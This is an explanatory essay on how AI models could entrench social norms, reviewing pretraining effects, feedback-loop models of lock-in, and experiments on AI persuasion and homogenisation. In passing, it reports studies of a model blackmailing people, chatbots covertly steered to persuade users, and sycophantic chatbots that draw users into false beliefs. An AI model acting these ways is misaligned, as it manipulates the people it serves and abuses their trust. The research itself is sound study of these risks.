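A pretrained model also learns from articles, forum posts and stories about AI, and if it is then trained to act as an AI system, it may behave as they describe. Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, tested this by pretraining otherwise similar models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, and more about good behaviour made them behave better. Post-training removed much, but not all, of the difference. In the blackmail experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped improve a model's conduct.

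A new model might also inherit the norms of a particular predecessor by this route. The web contains many complaints, jokes and transcripts about what ChatGPT or Claude will and won't do, and a new model with the same name might treat them as descriptions of itself. These could have a stronger effect than descriptions of AI in general, but this is conjecture. Post-training might also remove most of the effect, as it did in the experiments. Even if norms can pass on this way, the effect would mainly be limited to behaviour that people talk about. People noticed when chatbots refused harmless requests, but an answer that defines a family as a married couple with children may pass without comment.

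### Habits of companies and customers

Norms can also persist because people choose to keep them or never get round to changing them. The leading developers publish model specifications, which state how their models should behave, and present them as temporary. OpenAI says its specification is meant to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. But several ordinary features of company life could make large revisions rare.

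A company will find it easier to make small edits to a model's specification than to reconsider what the rules should be. The specification is a compromise among lawyers, safety researchers, product teams and executives, and reopening it means negotiating with all of them again. The company may also have built its training methods around the existing document. Because the current rules have been used in an enormous number of conversations, staff know where they go wrong, while a new rule could fail in ways nobody has seen. People who helped write the old rules may also like them.

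Time pressure could strengthen this tendency. If AI systems began designing their successors within weeks, the people in charge would face many urgent decisions and might copy the existing specification into each new model as the safe choice. A far more capable system could then follow rules meant for a chatbot. AI could help people rewrite the rules just as quickly, but there is no clear measure of whether a moral code has improved. Developers who suspected a model of bad intentions would also have good reason not to let it edit the next model's rules.

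Customers also resist change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but many users protested and the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. This is the clearest evidence that users can keep an old model in service, but it is only moderate evidence about norms, because users mostly missed GPT-4o's warmth and manner, and there is little sign that they were defending its moral views. The protest delayed the model's withdrawal by about six months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT the following February.

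Businesses that build on a model have a more practical reason to object to changes in its norms. Their software may rely on the model to refuse certain requests, and if a new version stopped refusing them, each business would have to add its own filter. Old technical standards often survive because many products depend on them. This pressure applies only to existing uses, though, and the most important uses of AI may not exist yet.

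Public expectations could protect good norms in the same way. If people are used to chatbots discussing the government impartially, a company or politician who wanted a partisan one would have to break visibly with that standard. Close public scrutiny might also discourage any change, good or bad, if every revision looks like a favour to one side. The strength of this effect is hard to predict. It could grow if only a few companies can train leading models or if specifications become a partisan issue, and weaken if many companies offer models that behave differently.

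Caution inside companies is probably the strongest of these pressures, because large organisations are generally cautious. Technical inheritance should be easier to overcome when a behaviour is narrow and people have noticed it, since a developer can write training examples against it. A broad moral outlook is likely to be harder to change, especially if staff and users share it and so don't recognise it as a choice. Developers can make some of this inertia easier to overcome by preparing for revisions in advance.

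## Two mathematical models of feedback between AI and its users

Norms also pass back and forth between an AI model and its users, in the kind of feedback loop that Weidinger and colleagues envisaged. Two groups of researchers have described such loops with equations. In one set of equations, a population becomes certain of something false, while in the other, people follow social change after a delay. Neither is evidence that this is happening, but both include quantities that could make feedback harmless or harmful, such as how much users trust the AI and how quickly it learns from them.

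### How a group becomes certain of a false value

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as the "irreversible entrenchment of a belief". In their model, N agents (one AI and N − 1 human users) all try to estimate the same unknown number, μ. In each round, every agent takes a new measurement of μ, with random error. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements so far. The certainty of a belief is its precision, or 1 divided by its variance. If one measurement has variance σ², the average of t measurements has precision t/σ², so private certainty grows at a steady rate.

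Agents also hear from one another. Each combines its private belief with what it hears to form an aggregate belief, and this is the only belief it reports to others. The precision of the aggregate beliefs, q, follows the rule

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

where p is the private precision and W is the trust matrix. Each entry in the matrix is the share of one agent's stated precision that another agent accepts. An entry of 0 means ignoring the other agent, and 1 means taking its certainty at face value. The mean of an aggregate belief is an average of the agent's private mean and the means it hears, weighted by the same precisions. In the version for chatbots, the AI gives every user a trust of λ₁, every user gives the AI a trust of λ₂, and users never hear from each other.

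A user who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence counts some measurements twice, because the answer partly reflects what the user told the AI a round earlier. The user then reports a more confident belief, and the AI, which also treats users as independent sources, counts those measurements again. Each trip around this loop multiplies the old precision by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The effect of the repeated measurements eventually fades if this product is below 1, but if it is above 1, their effect strengthens and precision grows exponentially. New measurements still arrive at a constant rate, so they count for less and less, and the group keeps whatever error it had early on.

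The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 in each direction, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. With a trust of 0.11, it is 1.21 and the group settles on a false value. The table shows one user in both cases, with the precision of a single measurement set to 1.

| Round | Precision, trust 0.09 | Weight of own measurements | Precision, trust 0.11 | Weight of own measurements |
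|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 40% | 43 | 23% |
| 50 | 238 | 21% | 6,764 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 524 | 19% | 832,000 | 0.01% |

Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0, it also approached the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1, every run ended on a false value. Their general theorem, which covers any pattern of trust, replaces the product with the spectral radius of W, the factor by which each pass through the matrix multiplies precision in the long run. With one AI, the spectral radius is the square root of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the threshold is the same.

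The printed theorem mistakenly uses the symbol for the private mean, which would imply that a user's own average never reaches the truth. In fact, an average of independent, unbiased measurements approaches μ whatever anyone else believes. The proof in the appendix defines the error using the aggregate mean, so the theorem is about the beliefs people hold after listening to the AI.

"False" also needs care, since the theorem shows only that the group won't converge exactly on μ. In the example with a trust of 0.11, the final error would typically be about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because even the early rounds average the measurements of 100 people. But the group is far too confident. By round 100, a user's stated precision implies an error about 25 times smaller than the real one. The result is more worrying if people's early errors are not independent, because averaging won't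 remove a prejudice that everyone starts with.

### What the threshold depends on

The model assumes a fixed true value, μ. Philosophers disagree about whether norms have a true value, and nobody can measure one with random errors as one might measure a length. One could read μ as the view people would reach after enough experience and argument. Qiu and colleagues suggest that where no objective truth exists, a population could converge on harmful beliefs such as racism, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

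We can learn more about moral change from the equations if we let μ change. Suppose it jumps to a new value after round 50. By round 100, someone relying only on their own measurements has moved halfway to the new value on average. A user in the group with a trust of 0.09 has moved 45% of the way, and one in the group with a trust of 0.11 has moved 0.8%. A loop that does little harm while the truth stays the same can therefore almost completely prevent users from responding when it changes.

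The number of users has an even larger effect. With a million users, a trust of just over 0.001 in each direction passes the threshold, so lock-in would seem nearly inevitable for a popular chatbot if trust stayed the same as the number of users grew. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each source less as a group grows, and that a poll of 5 million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the product is λ₂ for any number of users. Lock-in then requires users to treat the AI as more certain than it claims to be.

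It therefore matters greatly whether real training resembles adding up people's certainty or averaging their views. Neither next-word prediction nor preference optimisation matches the equations exactly. Next-word prediction is closer to averaging, because it rewards a model for matching the share of writers who hold a view, however many writers there are. Preference optimisation can be closer to adding. Dierking and colleagues found that it could turn a modest majority among raters into a much more lopsided default answer.

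An appendix extends the result to users with different levels of trust that change slowly over time. Each user contributes the product of the AI's trust in that user and the user's trust in the AI, and lock-in follows if the sum of these products stays above 1 by some margin. A few sceptical users therefore won't prevent lock-in if the others trust the AI enough.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much people trust AI. They used data from an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. The AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet they gave its information only 0.285 of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. If λ₂ were 0.285, a group of 100 would pass the threshold once the AI accepted more than 3.5% of each user's stated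 certainty. But these were test questions with correct answers, and people may trust a chatbot more or less on moral questions.

Low trust can also protect people who don't notice the double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this mistake, known as correlation neglect, as taking agreement between two sources for independent confirmation. The mistake does harm only when the sources share evidence. Kong and colleagues tried to estimate how well people allow for this overlap, but their data contained too little of it for a firm answer. The assumption that nobody notices the loop therefore remains largely untested.

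*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. The user could become confident in a false belief even after being told that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so warning users might not be enough to prevent false beliefs. The feedback is between one user and one chatbot, so the result doesn't show that a whole population would behave the same way.

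*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops the false assumption that users never talk to each other. In its model, each person's new belief is a weighted average of their acquaintances' beliefs and the AI's output, with weights that always add up to 1. The AI's new output is an average of its previous output and the population's current beliefs. Adding users can't push this loop past a threshold, because nobody's certainty accumulates. People always reach agreement, with or without AI, and the harm is the distance between the belief they agree on and an equal average of what everyone knew at the start.

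This model is especially relevant to unrepresentative training data. The population consists of a majority and a minority who each talk mostly among themselves, so the majority already has too much influence. If the AI's training gives the majority enough extra weight, the AI makes the final belief worse, and segregation increases the damage. When the majority is twice the size of the minority (67% of the population), this is certain to happen once the majority has more than 80% of the training weight. Giving the minority most of the weight doesn't reliably fix the problem. When people rely on the AI only a little, doing so helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low or high levels.

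Acemoglu and colleagues also found a threshold in how quickly the AI updates to match people's current beliefs. Some choices of training weights improve learning across the range of societies they consider if the AI updates slowly enough, but essentially none do if it updates faster than the threshold. They also show that replacing several local AIs, each trained on the people who know most about a topic, with one global AI worsens learning on at least one topic. But people in this model receive no new evidence after the start, so it can't show whether new evidence would eventually correct the error.

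### Personal assistants in a changing society

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider a different arrangement, in which every user has a personal assistant. Their model, developed at Google DeepMind, has three moving parts. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the environment, meaning the norms that would work best under current social conditions. Leaving out small random changes, the update rules are

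M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + s(V̄(t) − V(t))

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate and is unrelated to the trust values above. The user learns from the environment at rate w and moves towards the average of their social contacts, V̄, at rate s. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them. That picture comes from past behaviour, so the assistant pulls the user towards their own past.

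Suppose the environment moves steadily at speed v. After a while, everything moves at that speed, and the lags stop changing. For M to move at speed v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant's picture trails the user by v/λ. If all users move together, social influence cancels out. For V to move at speed v, the pull of the environment must supply that speed and also overcome the pull of the assistant:

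w(E − V) = v + αv/λ

The user's lag behind the environment is therefore v(1 + α/λ)/w. With v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the lag is 0.1 when α is 0, and a fairly modest pull of α = 0.1 triples it to 0.3.

The paper derives the same formula for a single user, (α + λ)v/(λw), by setting the rates of change of the lags to zero. An appendix shows that social ties don't affect the average lag when everyone faces the same environment, because friends are, on average, equally far behind.

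The formula also implies that an assistant does less harm if it learns faster. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 in the example cuts the lag from 0.3 to 0.12. Fast updating helps here because the user is learning from the world and the assistant has to keep up. Acemoglu and colleagues find that fast updating is risky, but they model a shared AI in a closed population, where it mostly picks up opinions it has already influenced.

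Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, any increase in α makes a user's results worse, so the best pull is none. This result is nearly assumed by the model, because the assistant learns only from its user and so can never provide new information about the environment. A real assistant also has information about other people and recent events, and could introduce a new norm to someone who would otherwise have heard of it later.

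The reverse can also happen if people learn about society mainly through the assistant. In an extension of the model, the assistant's picture of the user influences a fraction of what the user perceives. When that fraction is one half, the lag in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.8, because the user learns more slowly from the environment and is pulled more strongly towards the past.

A further extension comes closest to the claim that AI slows moral change in society as a whole. Laws and institutions partly follow public opinion, so the environment now moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ, in addition to changing for outside reasons. With κ = 0.1 and the other figures as before, society changes at half the speed that outside causes alone would produce if the assistants exert no pull, and at a quarter of that speed if they do. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation",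 in which people lag behind their institutions and this lag slows the institutions' own change.

### Shocks and trust traps

The steady-drift formula doesn't cover sudden changes, such as a new technology that makes old habits unworkable. To study these, the researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. Values had 60 dimensions, 40 for society-wide norms and 20 for the norms of local groups. The researchers moved the society-wide norms by 0.8 units, then counted the steps until average utility, a measure of how well people's values fit the environment, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and became much slower when α was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

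In a shorter run with a larger shock of 1.5 units, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 remained far from the new norms. The paper describes the second group as trapped. But another appendix proves that the basic model is always stable, so the effects of any single shock eventually fade. Under the paper's equations and default settings, the strongly influenced group still had about 37% of its original gap when the run ended, 120 steps after the shock, and the gap was still closing. Lock-in here means slow recovery, which may still be harmful if each step represents a long time, but it isn't irreversible, as Qiu and colleagues' definition requires.

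These users also have little reason to abandon their assistants. In the model, the probability of using an assistant depends only on the distance between the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them. If the two are close, use stays high even when both are far from the environment, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Under steady change, the distance between the user's values and the assistant's estimate is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. At the paper's default sensitivity, a user in the worked example would consult the assistant 82% of the time whether its pull was zero or strong enough to triple the lag.

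Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding how outdated the assistant's picture has become. As the model's sycophancy setting approaches its maximum, the probability of use approaches 100%, however outdated that picture is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how agreement could strengthen a user's existing view. If an AI selects examples that fit what the user already suspects, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

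The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull weakens while the user is far from the environment and returns to normal as the user catches up. In a simulated shock, users with a fixed α of 0.8 stayed near their old values, while adaptive alignment let them move away. But weakening the pull wasn't enough if the assistant kept learning slowly, because what it had learned stayed near the old norms and drew users back once the pull returned. Speeding up its learning during the shock largely solved this. Tomašev and colleagues caution that these rapid adjustments could make the system swing back and forth.

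### A shared model or a personal one

The two main models describe different failures. Qiu and colleagues model a single AI that merges everyone's beliefs, so each extra user strengthens the feedback and the population ends up sharing the same mistake. They also looked for signs of this in simulated conversations and real chat records. Tomašev and colleagues model assistants that keep each person near their own past, so the number of users doesn't affect the feedback and differences between people can persist. In this model, users agree too much only if social pressure is strong or the assistants have something in common.

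Today's chatbots do have something in common, because a developer gives everyone the same model. The DeepMind paper covers this in an extension that pulls every assistant towards a fixed set of developer-defined values. In the worked example, two groups face opposite environments, at +1 and −1, and never talk to each other. If the developer's values lie at 0 and influence the assistant as strongly as the user does, the groups end up at about +0.67 and −0.67, so the shared values remove a third of the difference between them.

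The paper analyzes a fixed environment. If the environment keeps changing while the developer's values stay the same, then under the same equations users move at only two-thirds of the environment's speed, so their lag grows for as long as the change continues instead of settling at 0.3. This case is probably the closest match to the outdated definition of a family, a default answer that every user receives regardless of their history. The developer can stop the lag from growing by revising the values, so the result depends heavily on how often that happens.

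### Whether following the environment is good

In the DeepMind model, a person does better the closer their values are to E. This assumption is reasonable for norms that help people coordinate, such as how colleagues address each other or how a family divides work when both parents have jobs. It is much less reasonable when a society is changing for the worse. If a government begins to persecute a minority and most people go along with it, someone who keeps their old values counts as poorly adapted in the model, and a rising lag counts as a failure.

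Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that an assistant's attachment to a user's earlier values could protect against, for example, the erosion of human rights. Adaptive alignment would remove that protection just when it was needed, because the attachment would weaken as the user's values and society's diverged.

It also requires someone to measure that distance. The researchers say a real system would need a substitute signal, and the obvious candidates, such as opinion polls or current writing, show which norms are popular. A system that used them would follow a majority that began persecuting people as readily as one that stopped. The lag formula can therefore estimate how late people will be in following a change, but whether they should follow it requires a separate moral argument.

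## Evidence that AI use narrows people's views

The case for a feedback loop needs evidence from real users, because equations alone can't tell us how much people trust AI or how quickly its influence fades. A loop that narrows a society's views has three links: models influence people, those people become more alike, and new models learn from them. Researchers have tested the first link far more thoroughly than the other two.

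### How far AI moves opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

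On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion from the assistant, yet even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that people who write with AI spend less effort searching their own memory for ideas and more on judging and developing the AI's ideas, so a view the assistant never raises may not occur to them.

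Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

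Newer models can be very persuasive in open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In text conversations about UK policy, AI raised people's agreement with a position by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, raised it by about 8. In a separate test, AI increased donations to charity by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

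In all these experiments, the people whose opinions the researchers measured could not choose the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when users choose it themselves. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for an eight-week trial. For one group, it argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

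Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts amount to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift can't be distinguished from zero, although the covert argument's shift on the full three-question scale was barely statistically significant.

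The covert argument had few chances to work. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even for people who did receive the argument. Brevity may also have mattered, because the sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

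### Which experiment resembles everyday use

AI's success against champion debaters is a poor guide to the influence of an assistant's defaults, because an assistant that defines a family as a married couple with children isn't trying to win an argument or producing a stream of facts. The covert campaign by Velez and colleagues is a closer comparison because people used the chatbot for their own purposes, but it concerned a single policy, while defaults can affect any subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A norm about families can also appear in a wedding speech or a bedtime story, which wouldn't normally count as political.

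The closest match is probably an experiment in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries. Others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o had written without instructions to favour any side, and their opinions on related issues were 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than those of the Wikipedia readers. The effect was not significant within any one group of liberals, moderates or conservatives, and participants took the survey straight after reading.

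The table puts these results on a common scale and also includes a test by Velez and colleagues, who paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably.

| What people did | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Had one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | Velez and colleagues |
| Wrote one post with a slanted assistant | 0.19 to 0.22 | Jakesch and colleagues |
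| Discussed a set topic with a slanted chatbot | 0.17 | Velez and colleagues |
| Read two default AI summaries | 0.14 | Shu and colleagues |
| Used a covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 | Velez and colleagues |

The topics and questions differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. All but the last row come from tasks in which people had to engage with the subject, and their effects are at least four times as large as the covert campaign's. The effect of everyday defaults on any one issue is probably nearer the bottom of the table, but they cover far more issues.

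People may also resist influence they notice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT after warning some of them that its training data favoured the opposing party. The chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was biased. In the basic income experiment, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

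A default norm may not provoke this resistance, because people can easily mistake it for a neutral answer. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant, but only 10% of participants who already agreed with it, and 30% of those who disagreed, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

### Whether the effects last

The effects of persuasion usually fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 in three weeks. Conspiracy beliefs seem to be an exception. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short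 conversations with AI reduced such beliefs by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

Unlike a single conversation, a default may reach users again before its effect has faded, which could maintain a small shift in their views or gradually increase it. Velez and colleagues tested for this build-up by asking participants about basic income every week, but they found no detectable effect in any of the seven weekly surveys. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, yet their views shifted no further. Their exposure was still low, at an average of 1.9 such conversations in eight weeks, so the result is weak evidence about a norm that someone encounters every day.

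### Whether people become more alike

Influence alone doesn't make people more alike. If AI moves everyone's opinion by the same amount, the average changes, but people remain as far apart as before. Their views converge only if the people furthest from the model's position move more. Suppose each person moves a fraction k of the way from their own opinion x to the model's position D. The new opinion is

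x′ = (1 − k)x + kD

and the gap between any two people shrinks by the fraction k. With k at 0.1, everyone ends up 10% closer together.

The persuasion experiments give little evidence of this pattern. Shu and colleagues also tested summaries with a deliberately liberal slant, which moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by nearly the same amount (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points). Summaries with a conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives, which would push the groups further apart. The covert chatbot pushed people towards each other, but only because the researchers told it to argue against each user's existing view.

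*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, another experiment, tested GPT-4's effect on 1,968 people and suggests that AI may loosen opinions instead of hardening them. This counts against a simple version of lock-in, in which chatbots make people more certain of what they already believe. However, people who hold their views less firmly may also be easier to move toward the same default views.

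There is better evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal et al., 2024) compared Indian and American participants who wrote with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American style, as the formula predicts if the model's position is close to that of Americans.

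The amount of convergence depends on the model. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in word suggestions, cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. A model tuned on human feedback made the essays more alike, but the base version of GPT-3 did not. This fits Dierking and colleagues' finding that post-training can concentrate a model's answers on one perspective.

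Switching to another chatbot may not restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that a model tends to repeat itself when answering open-ended questions, and that models from different developers give very similar answers.

People can write more alike without coming to share the same beliefs. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about a festival may celebrate the festival exactly as before. But a language model learns from text and has no access to the writers' beliefs. If enough people publish wording that an assistant suggested, the next training corpus will contain more of that assistant's norms even if nobody has changed their mind. The small effects on opinion therefore don't rule out a feedback loop through text.

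### When a model learns from people's judgements

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) reproduced part of the loop in a laboratory. Fifty people viewed groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

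A second set of participants then judged faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Before using the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While using it, they did so 56.3% of the time, and the figure reached 61% in the last block of trials. Because they answered before seeing the classifier's judgement each time, they had learned the bias and weren't simply copying its answers. When other participants went through the same procedure with human partners, their bias didn't grow.

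The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% "more sad". When nearly every answer was correct, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When the answers were random, it chose "more sad" every time, because it had nothing else to learn from and always giving the more common answer was its best strategy. Similarly, a language model decoded at a temperature near zero almost always gives the answer it rates most probable, even when people are divided over a norm.

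Participants also deferred more to partners labeled as AI, whether or not the label was true. When an AI partner disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI, but 17% of the time if the researchers had told them it was human. When the partner was a human described as an AI, they changed their answer 32% of the time.

Feedback can also help. In another task, where participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right, an accurate algorithm improved their own estimates. A biased algorithm changed their estimates just as much, but they believed it had influenced them less than the accurate one had.

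Unlike judgements about faces and dots, norms may not have correct answers. One experiment came closer to a social norm by using Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. But the researchers didn't train a new model on the participants' altered judgements in either experiment, so they didn't test whether those judgements would influence it.

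### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues simulated the whole loop with 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They took four topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The topics included whether population decline is good for young people and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Each agent began with a written opinion. In every round, another copy of the model, presented to the agents as an expert, read all their opinions and issued a combined statement. The agents then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert.

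Another model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposing positions at the two ends. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, the agents started in two camps with an average score near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them scored around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the result held across eight runs.

The extreme endpoints are puzzling. If the expert merely averaged the agents' opinions, two balanced camps should meet somewhere in the middle. Something else must have pushed them to one side, and the language model itself is an obvious suspect. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, identify three biases in simulated debates of this kind:

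- Agents drift towards the model's default stance on the topic.
- They tend to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains.
- They stay close to the opinion of the agent that spoke first.

Any of these could produce convergence without the feedback loop Qiu and colleagues had in mind. Repeating the simulation with an expert that never reads the agents' opinions would test this. If the agents still ended up near 0.9, the loop would not be the cause. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, a limitation Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulation shows that language models can converge on a view by exchanging messages, which is weak evidence about people.

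### Signs in real chat records

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They reasoned that if the loop exists, users should bring up a narrower range of ideas over time, and the narrowing should speed up when a new model version is released, because it has learned from more recent human data.

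They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then grouped these into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches and broader clusters nearer the root. The main analysis covered the "value-laden" concepts, the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely two randomly chosen concepts are related. For each pair, it finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If the tree has |T| concepts and that cluster has |C|, then

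D = 1 − log(average of |T|/|C|) / log |T|

In a tree of a million concepts, D is 1 if the smallest cluster containing both concepts in a pair is always the whole tree, 0.5 if that cluster always has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if every pair is the same concept twice. Unlike a simple count of topics, D reflects how similar the concepts are, so two concepts about church weddings give a lower value than a wedding and a tax.

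However, the measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose one concept accounts for a tenth of all mentions and the others are completely unrelated. About 1% of random pairs will then match that concept with itself. For those pairs |T|/|C| is a million, which raises the average to about 10,000 and cuts D from 1 to 0.33. A single news story that many users ask about could therefore look like a collapse in the variety of their ideas.

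To look for an effect of new versions, Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend bends at a particular date. In its simplest form, it fits the line

D(t) = a + bt + c · max(0, t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date of the version change, b is the slope before it and c is the change in slope. If diversity was rising by 0.02 a month and then rises by only 0.005, c is −0.015, even though diversity is still rising. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually and shouldn't cause a sudden bend on that date.

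The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three version changes the researchers could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. But at the later GPT-3.5-turbo change, the trend on another measure, based on the spread of topics, bent slightly upward.

Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually, which helps rule out the explanation that each new version attracted different people. Version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six combinations of measures and data they tried, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. They describe the evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain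 why diversity dropped.

A bend at a version change also doesn't show that feedback caused it. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse different requests or write in another style, and any of these could change what people ask. Feedback is a particularly doubtful explanation for GPT-3.5-turbo, because OpenAI listed the same training cutoff, September 2021, for its successive versions, so they could have learned from newer users only through post-training. A more direct test would check whether users moved towards the ideas that the new version had picked up from earlier users.

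A narrower range of topics also doesn't mean a narrower range of values. If one person asks ChatGPT for arguments for abortion and another asks for arguments against it, they have opposite aims but mention the same concept, and people who agree about everything can still discuss many subjects. WildChat records what people typed into a chatbot, but nobody surveyed them about their beliefs before or after. It also can't show whether the narrowing lasted once they stopped using the model, which matters because Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible.

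### What a longer experiment could test

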